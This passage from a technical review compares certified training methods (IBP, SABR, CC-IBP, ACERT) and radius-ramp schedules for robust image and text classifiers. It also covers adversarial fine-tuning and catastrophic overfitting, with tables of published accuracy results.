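|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84% / 97.95% | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.30% / 98.43% | 99.25% / 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67% / 93.10% | 98.75% / 93.40% | 98.81% / 93.58% | 98.80% / 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 79.24% / 62.84% | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% |
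| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92% / 17.87% | 28.85% / 20.46% | 38.61% / 26.39% | 37.56% / 26.09% |

At 2/255, SABR gains about 12 points of standard accuracy and 10 points of certified accuracy over plain IBP. The stronger verifier accounts for only a small part of this, since plain IBP was still more than 8 points behind after the later tuning in CTBENCH.

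At 8/255, SABR's gain in certified accuracy over IBP is so small that the use of a stronger verifier can account for it. When Müller and colleagues checked the published IBP network with branch and bound, its certified accuracy rose to 35.30%, and a SABR network reached 35.25% with the same verifier. SABR's benefit at this radius is about three points of standard accuracy. SortNet, a generalisation of the ℓ∞-distance networks described earlier, has a higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than all of these methods, at 40.39%.

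Much of the difference between SABR and the mixed losses on TinyImageNet comes from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR on that dataset, it performed about as well as their own methods. They chose their settings using the evaluation images, which they describe as common practice in the field, so all of these scores are probably slightly too high.

The choice of verifier matters even more for the mixed losses. For the CC-IBP network at 2/255, branch and bound certified 63.78% of the test images, the better of linear and interval bounds certified 52.37%, and interval bounds alone certified none. A very good network trained with these losses can therefore have a verified error of 100% under interval bounds, which would indicate a stalled ramp in plain IBP. Monitoring training with these methods requires linear bounds, or branch and bound on a small sample of images.

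*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies SABR's boxes outside classification, to variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress images and reconstruct them. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, boxes with a tenth of the full radius improved the certified score by about 1% and the baseline score by roughly 15%.

### A separate radius for each example

ACERT, introduced in *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023), trains the network on each image at its own certified radius, which is the largest radius at which IBP can currently certify that image. Misclassified images get a radius of zero, and no radius may exceed a fixed cap.

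Since the IBP bound on the margin is continuous and never increases as the radius grows, a standard root-finding algorithm can locate the certified radius, where the bound reaches zero. In the two-neuron example, the bound is 0.4 − 6ε, so the certified radius is about 0.067. In practice, two iterations per batch are precise enough. They increase the time per training step from 0.02 to 0.07 seconds, but lengthen the full CIFAR-10 run only from 6.1 to 7.2 hours.

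ACERT then minimises the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits at that radius. Nurlanov and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to show that raising the bound there also increases the certified radius. If a weight update raises the bound in the example by 0.01, the radius grows by 0.01/6, or about 0.0017.

ACERT changes which images influence training most. Under plain IBP, images with the most negative margin bounds have the largest losses, and some of them may be impossible to certify at the full radius. Under ACERT, every correctly classified image whose certified radius is below the cap has a margin bound of zero. With two classes, each of these images has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of its certified radius. Misclassified images contribute only their ordinary classification loss.

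ACERT achieves higher standard accuracy but certifies fewer images at the full target radius. Nurlanov and colleagues compare it with plain IBP and with IBP that keeps a weight of κ = 0.8 on the clean loss, using interval bounds as the verifier. The last column gives the average certified radius over the test images as a share of the cap, 8.8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 8/255 | Average certified radius |
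|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | 41.23% |
| IBP with κ = 0.8 | 62.83% | 23.71% | 40.70% |
| ACERT | 62.21% | 26.61% | 41.80% |

ACERT gains 13 points of standard accuracy over plain IBP and loses 8 points of certified accuracy at 8/255. Its average certified radius is about the same, because it certifies more images at small radii and fewer at large ones. Adding clean loss to IBP raises standard accuracy by about as much but lowers certified accuracy by 11 points. ACERT is therefore the better trade-off, but it is a poor choice when only certified accuracy at the target radius matters.

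A simpler version avoids root finding by giving misclassified images a radius of zero and all others the full cap. It gets part of the benefit, raising standard accuracy to 54.35% and the average certified radius to 42.37% in the same training time as plain IBP.

### Whether these methods still need a ramp

All of these methods still ramp the radius. The table gives the length of the ramp and of the whole run, in epochs:

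| Dataset and radius | SABR | CC-IBP and MTL-IBP | ACERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 70 | 20 of 70 | about 20 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 of 160 | 80 of 160 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (8.8/255 for ACERT) | 80 of 180 | 80 of 260 | about 80 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 of 180 | 80 of 160 | about 80 of 200 |

These methods follow the set-up of Shi and colleagues, including the initialisation and the fading penalties. λ and α stay constant throughout, so in SABR the region that the attack searches and the box inside it grow together as the radius increases. In ACERT, the ramp raises the cap on the certified radii.

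Neither Müller and colleagues nor De Palma and colleagues report a run without a ramp, so their results cannot show whether their methods need one. Nurlanov and colleagues did remove it, for ACERT and for IBP on CIFAR-10 with a final radius or cap of 8.8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy, with ramp | Standard accuracy, no ramp | Average certified radius, with ramp | Average certified radius, no ramp |
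|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 48.94% | 33.44% | 41.23% | 29.64% |
| IBP with κ = 0.8 | 62.84% | 52.10% | 40.70% | 37.10% |
| ACERT | 62.21% | 52.65% | 41.80% | 38.95% |
| ACERT with κ = 0.25 | 64.63% | 54.41% | 41.20% | 37.96% |

Every network became worse without a ramp, but none collapsed. Plain IBP still classified a third of the images correctly, whereas a constant answer would get 10%. The 2018 networks failed completely on MNIST at 0.4. The batch normalisation and initialisation that Shi and colleagues added probably explain part of the difference, although the dataset and radius differ too. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10, the ramp now seems to add about 15 points of standard accuracy but not to be necessary for learning.

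ACERT lost almost 10 points of standard accuracy without a ramp, even though an untrained network certifies almost nothing and so nearly every image already starts with a radius close to zero. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that the few images with large certified radii constrain the network too strongly early in training, and that the cap prevents this.

ACERT loses less than plain IBP when the ramp is removed, but IBP with a heavily weighted clean loss does nearly as well. Much of ACERT's advantage may therefore come from training misclassified images on their clean loss rather than from the exact radii. The comparison is also limited because most results come from single runs and only ACERT uses a cyclic learning rate.

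A rough calculation suggests that whether SABR's smaller box is a suitable starting point depends on the radius. At 8/255, with the 3,000-fold amplification calculated earlier for an untrained network, SABR's λ of 0.7 lowers the half-width at the last hidden layer only from about 94 to 66, so the box is nearly as unsuitable as the full region. The mixed losses help little more at this radius, because α = 0.5 only halves the weight of the exploding bound.

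At 2/255 with λ = 0.1, SABR's box has a half-width of 0.2/255 even at the end of training, and the corresponding width at the last hidden layer is about 2.4. The 2018 schedule for CIFAR-10 reaches a radius of 0.2/255 after about 1,100 of its 50,000 ramp steps. SABR may therefore need a ramp of only a few epochs at 2/255, instead of the 80 it inherited from plain IBP. A few runs with ramps of 0, 5 and 80 epochs would test this.

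## Growing the radius outside certified image classification

Adversarial training also benefits from growing the radius gradually, even though it computes no bounds. The benefit is usually small for networks that start from random weights and very large for some pretrained networks. Loose interval bounds therefore cannot be the only reason a gradual increase helps, and part of the explanation for interval training must apply to robust training in general.

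### Large radii without any bounds

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, for a linear classifier, a constant answer minimises the adversarial training loss once the radius is large enough. The reason follows from the earlier two-class example, where a feature could lower the loss only if its half-width r was smaller than S, half the distance between the class averages. In a linear classifier the features are the pixels, so r is ε, and zero weights are optimal if ε exceeds S for every pixel.

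The interval bounds in this test are exact because the classifier is linear. In a deep, untrained network, interval arithmetic produces a much larger r, thousands of times ε in the earlier calculation. Adversarial training deals only with the changes that a permitted image can cause.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, so Liu and colleagues measured the first 2,000 updates of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At larger radii the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the training error under attack fell more slowly. IBP fails differently, because its gradient at the full radius is large but mostly shrinks the weights.

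Adversarial training can also get stuck when neurons switch off. Liu and colleagues note that an inactive neuron's output does not depend on the perturbation, so the robust loss favours inactive neurons. If a whole layer switches off, the network's output is constant, as can also happen under IBP. This mostly happens in narrow networks at large radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, networks with 16 or fewer channels in their widest convolutional layer did not converge at a fixed radius but trained well when the radius was ramped up.

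The ramps increase the radius either linearly or along the rising part of a cosine wave, which starts more gently. In both cases, the radius stops growing when it reaches the target. The table compares a linear ramp with a fixed radius for networks of ordinary width. The attack is AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

| Network and radius | Standard error, fixed | Standard error, ramp | Attack error, fixed | Attack error, ramp |
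|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | 1.56% | 1.06% | 15.18% | 13.91% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.25% | 23.56% | 58.18% | 57.74% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.62% | 18.55% | 57.26% | 55.69% |

All three networks learn without a ramp, including the MNIST network at the radius where every IBP network of Gowal and colleagues failed. The ramp lowers attack error by less than two points. On MNIST that gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 1.5 points. However, a gradient-free attack showed a clearer difference there, 19.58% against 17.05%, with standard deviations below 0.5.

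Ramping up the learning rate did not have the same effect as ramping up the radius. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 10 epochs on MNIST while keeping ε at 0.4. At a final rate of 0.0001, the result was worse than with a radius ramp. At higher rates, some runs did well and others did not converge. Small early steps alone therefore do not explain why a radius ramp helps.

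They also identify a problem that a ramp cannot remove. A slight change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation, which makes the gradient jump. Their example has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε for positive θ and 1 − ε for negative θ. The slope is therefore (1 + ε)/2 just above θ = 0 and (1 − ε)/2 just below it, a jump of ε. At ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, so gradient descent can pass through zero to the useful negative weights. At ε = 1.2 they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model gives every input the same output.

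Unlike the CROWN loss, the adversarial loss is continuous, and only its gradient jumps. These jumps reach full size in the full-radius phase, no matter how gradually the radius grew. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found larger gradients and sharper minima at the end of training when ε was larger.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

The strongest evidence for gradually increasing the radius in training without certified bounds comes from fine-tuning, which adapts a network already trained on a large dataset to a new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to fine-tune all the weights of networks that had ordinary pretraining. At a fixed radius, the networks often learned the new task late or not at all.

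In standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With the radius fixed at 4/255, it began to rise at around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (everyday objects), epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Larger radii caused longer delays. The delay, measured as the time until accuracy passed 5%, had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of final accuracy. Some correlation is unavoidable when every run lasts 50 epochs, since a late start leaves less time to learn. Longer runs at a fixed radius would show how much of the accuracy loss is due to this shorter learning time.

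As a remedy, Ngnawé and colleagues train on clean inputs until epoch T₁, increase the radius linearly to its target between epochs T₁ and T₂, and keep it there from T₂ onwards.

They chose T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 based on the hardest case in their first experiments, a Swin transformer on the aircraft images. With standard fine-tuning, that network reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11. With a fixed radius, the average delay was about 37 epochs.

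They tested this schedule on six pretrained networks and five datasets, including photographs of 200 bird species (CUB) and 120 dog breeds. Three of the networks were convolutional and three were vision transformers, and one of each kind was pretrained on images with captions. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images, followed by accuracy under a 10-step AutoPGD attack, both averaged over the six networks.

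| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, ramp | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37% / 3.47% | 69.23% / 29.82% | 2.58% / 1.77% | 64.83% / 20.52% |
| Caltech256 | 65.42% / 43.00% | 81.02% / 48.93% | 50.37% / 25.67% | 75.48% / 33.55% |
| Cars | 25.73% / 14.22% | 82.43% / 45.33% | 4.65% / 2.50% | 77.25% / 28.45% |
| CUB | 47.24% / 23.56% | 77.39% / 34.60% | 19.45% / 5.26% | 70.16% / 17.44% |
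| Dogs | 46.00% / 18.82% | 70.82% / 21.50% | 19.95% / 5.66% | 59.02% / 8.59% |

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed radius and reused those settings for the ramp, which slightly favours the fixed radius. Even so, the ramp gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations at both radii.

Accuracy under attack improved less consistently. The fixed radius did better in 9 of 30 combinations at 4/255 and in 3 of 30 at 8/255. In all nine cases at 4/255, the fixed-radius network had learned the task reasonably well, with clean accuracy above 56%. Most of the robustness gained by growing the radius therefore comes from runs that would otherwise fail.

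Ngnawé and colleagues also report expected robustness, the average accuracy under attack over all radii from zero to the target. It is the attack-based counterpart of the average certified radius that Nurlanov and colleagues used. The ramp improved expected robustness in all 60 comparisons, partly because the measure includes accuracy at small radii. For a Swin network on the dog images at 8/255, it rose from 26.69% to 31.14%, although accuracy at the full radius fell from 11.08% to 8.73%.

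### Which parts of the fine-tuning schedule matter

The ablation varies T₁ and T₂ for the Swin transformer on Cars. These are some of the results at 8/255:

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed radius) | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 12 | 36.2% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 12 | 68.0% | 24.2% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden jump) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 78.1% | 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 (main schedule) | 78.0% | 23.5% |
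| 12 | 50 | 81.1% | 16.6% |
| 25 | 50 | 81.0% | 12.1% |

Small differences in the ablation may be noise, since the paper reports a clean accuracy of 6.5% for the fixed-radius setting in the ablation but 13.2% for the same setting in its main results.

After twelve clean epochs, the network classified well, but switching straight to 8/255 destroyed its accuracy, and it never recovered. The drop is far too large to be noise, so good clean accuracy is not enough to prepare a network for the full radius. A likely reason is that a network trained only on unperturbed images is confidently wrong under attack, so its loss and weight updates suddenly become very large.

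Time at the full radius matters too. With T₁ = 12, delaying the end of the ramp from epoch 30 to epoch 50 raised clean accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy under attack by ten. Ending the ramp at epoch 30 also worked better than the main schedule, with about the same clean accuracy and three points more under attack.

A further experiment shows that the order of the radii matters. Ngnawé and colleagues drew a random radius for each epoch, uniformly between zero and the target. These radii average half the target, almost the same as the main ramp's average of 0.51 of the target. On the aircraft images at 8/255, the Swin network reached a clean accuracy of 7.8% with random radii and 69.2% with the ramp.

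They also repeated the comparison with networks whose pretraining had already made them robust. For the convolutional network ConvNeXt on the aircraft images at 4/255, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were:

| Pretraining | Fixed radius | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% |
| Robust | 78.30% / 62.00% | 80.20% / 49.70% |

With robust pretraining, the fixed radius works and the ramp lowers robustness by 12 points, perhaps because the network loses some of it while ε is at or near zero. This supports the view that a ramp compensates for unsuitable starting weights. It is also a reason not to add one automatically when they are already suitable.

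The large gains may be specific to fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues cite two earlier studies of linear ramps in adversarial training from random weights. One found little benefit for residual networks, and the other found better clean and robust accuracy for vision transformers.

### Epsilon overfitting in fast adversarial training

A fixed radius can cause a different failure when the attack used in training takes very little compute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Networks trained this way can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

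Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute this partly to "epsilon overfitting". They trained a network at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to lower the loss around the points the training attack reached, but the loss between those points and the original image had become highly distorted.

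Their remedy is to vary the attack's step size, and their method, SORA, also adapts the range of sizes to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the slope along the attack direction falls to a fraction v of its initial value over a step α₀. If the loss is quadratic along that line, it peaks at

α₀ / (1 − v)

With v = 0.75, for example, the peak is four steps away. SORA estimates v from gradients that training already computes and uses this formula to set the maximum step, up to a cap. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. Teymourian and colleagues report that this consistently prevents catastrophic overfitting.

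A ramp is not an obvious substitute, because it ends at a fixed, large ε, where the network could start to overfit to a single step size. Interval training cannot overfit this way, because its box at 8/255 also contains every smaller perturbation. Low epsilon overfitting has a similar name but refers to a network adapting too closely to the small radii early in a ramp.

### Interval bounds for text

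Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel radius, but interval training can still enlarge the perturbation region gradually. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to keep the same prediction when an attacker replaces any number of words with similar ones. A typical film review in their data has about 10³¹ permitted versions. The network represents each word as a vector, so Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors for a word and all its substitutes in a box and apply IBP from there.

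Their ε is the fraction of the full box used in training, and it grows linearly from 0 to 1. If one coordinate of a word's vector is 0.2 and its substitutes' values there range from 0.1 to 0.6, the interval at ε = 0.5 runs from 0.15 to 0.4. The weight of the certified loss grows over the same period, which lasts 20 to 50 epochs depending on the model and task.

Jia and colleagues compared runs with and without this schedule. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 film reviews for three models. The bag-of-words model averages the word representations, the convolutional network first combines neighbouring words, and the LSTM reads the words in sequence.

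| Model | Both grow | Only the region grows | Only the loss weight grows | Neither grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 69.8% | 46.6% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional network | 72.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 63.0% | 43.7% | 62.0% |

The benefit of growing the region depends on the loss weight. Keeping the region fixed lowers the score by 5 to 22 points when the weight grows, and by 3.5, 9.2 and 1.0 points when the weight is constant. The sampling error for 1,000 reviews is about 1.5 points, so the LSTM's 1.0-point difference could be chance.

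None of these runs shows the collapse seen on MNIST. The reviews are split about equally between positive and negative, so a network that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50%. The two lowest results are below that, which suggests those networks gave varying answers but had intervals too wide to certify many of them. The models are also shallow, apart from the LSTM's long chain of steps, so their intervals have fewer layers in which to explode.

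In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, while an attacker could replace every word in between. They report that training got stuck unless it began with several clean epochs. With 50 clean epochs, a 50-epoch ramp and 17 final epochs, the network reached 100% certified accuracy.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained shallow convolutional networks against up to three typing errors or synonym substitutions. They lowered the weight of the clean loss from 1 to 0.25 but describe no growth of the perturbation region. They call the weight change effective but report no comparison without it. The region scales with the permitted number of substitutions, so in principle it could grow continuously from zero, but the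 networks trained successfully without this. On film reviews with up to three typing errors, 73.1% of answers were correct and robust under an exhaustive check, against 25.8% after adversarial training.

### What depends on interval bounds

In both certified and adversarial training, a network can learn to give the same answer for every input. Under IBP, larger networks are more at risk because their intermediate bounds explode more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, the narrowest networks needed the ramp most. A wide network that trains well under attack at a fixed radius may therefore still need a ramp when interval bounds replace the attack.

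The two kinds of training also change the network differently as ε grows. IBP training has to tighten the network's interval bounds, whereas PGD training leaves them very loose, as Mao and colleagues measured. A ramp in adversarial training therefore prepares the weights for attacks but not for interval bounds. An adversarially trained network still has very wide intervals, so if someone continues training it with IBP, a new ramp from a small radius is the safer choice.

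Advice on learning rates may not carry over either. Published IBP schedules lower the rate only after the ramp ends. Ngnawé and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve throughout fine-tuning, so it had probably fallen to about a sixth of its peak by the end of their ramp. Pretrained weights may need to change less than random ones, and adversarial training does not require them to give tight interval bounds.
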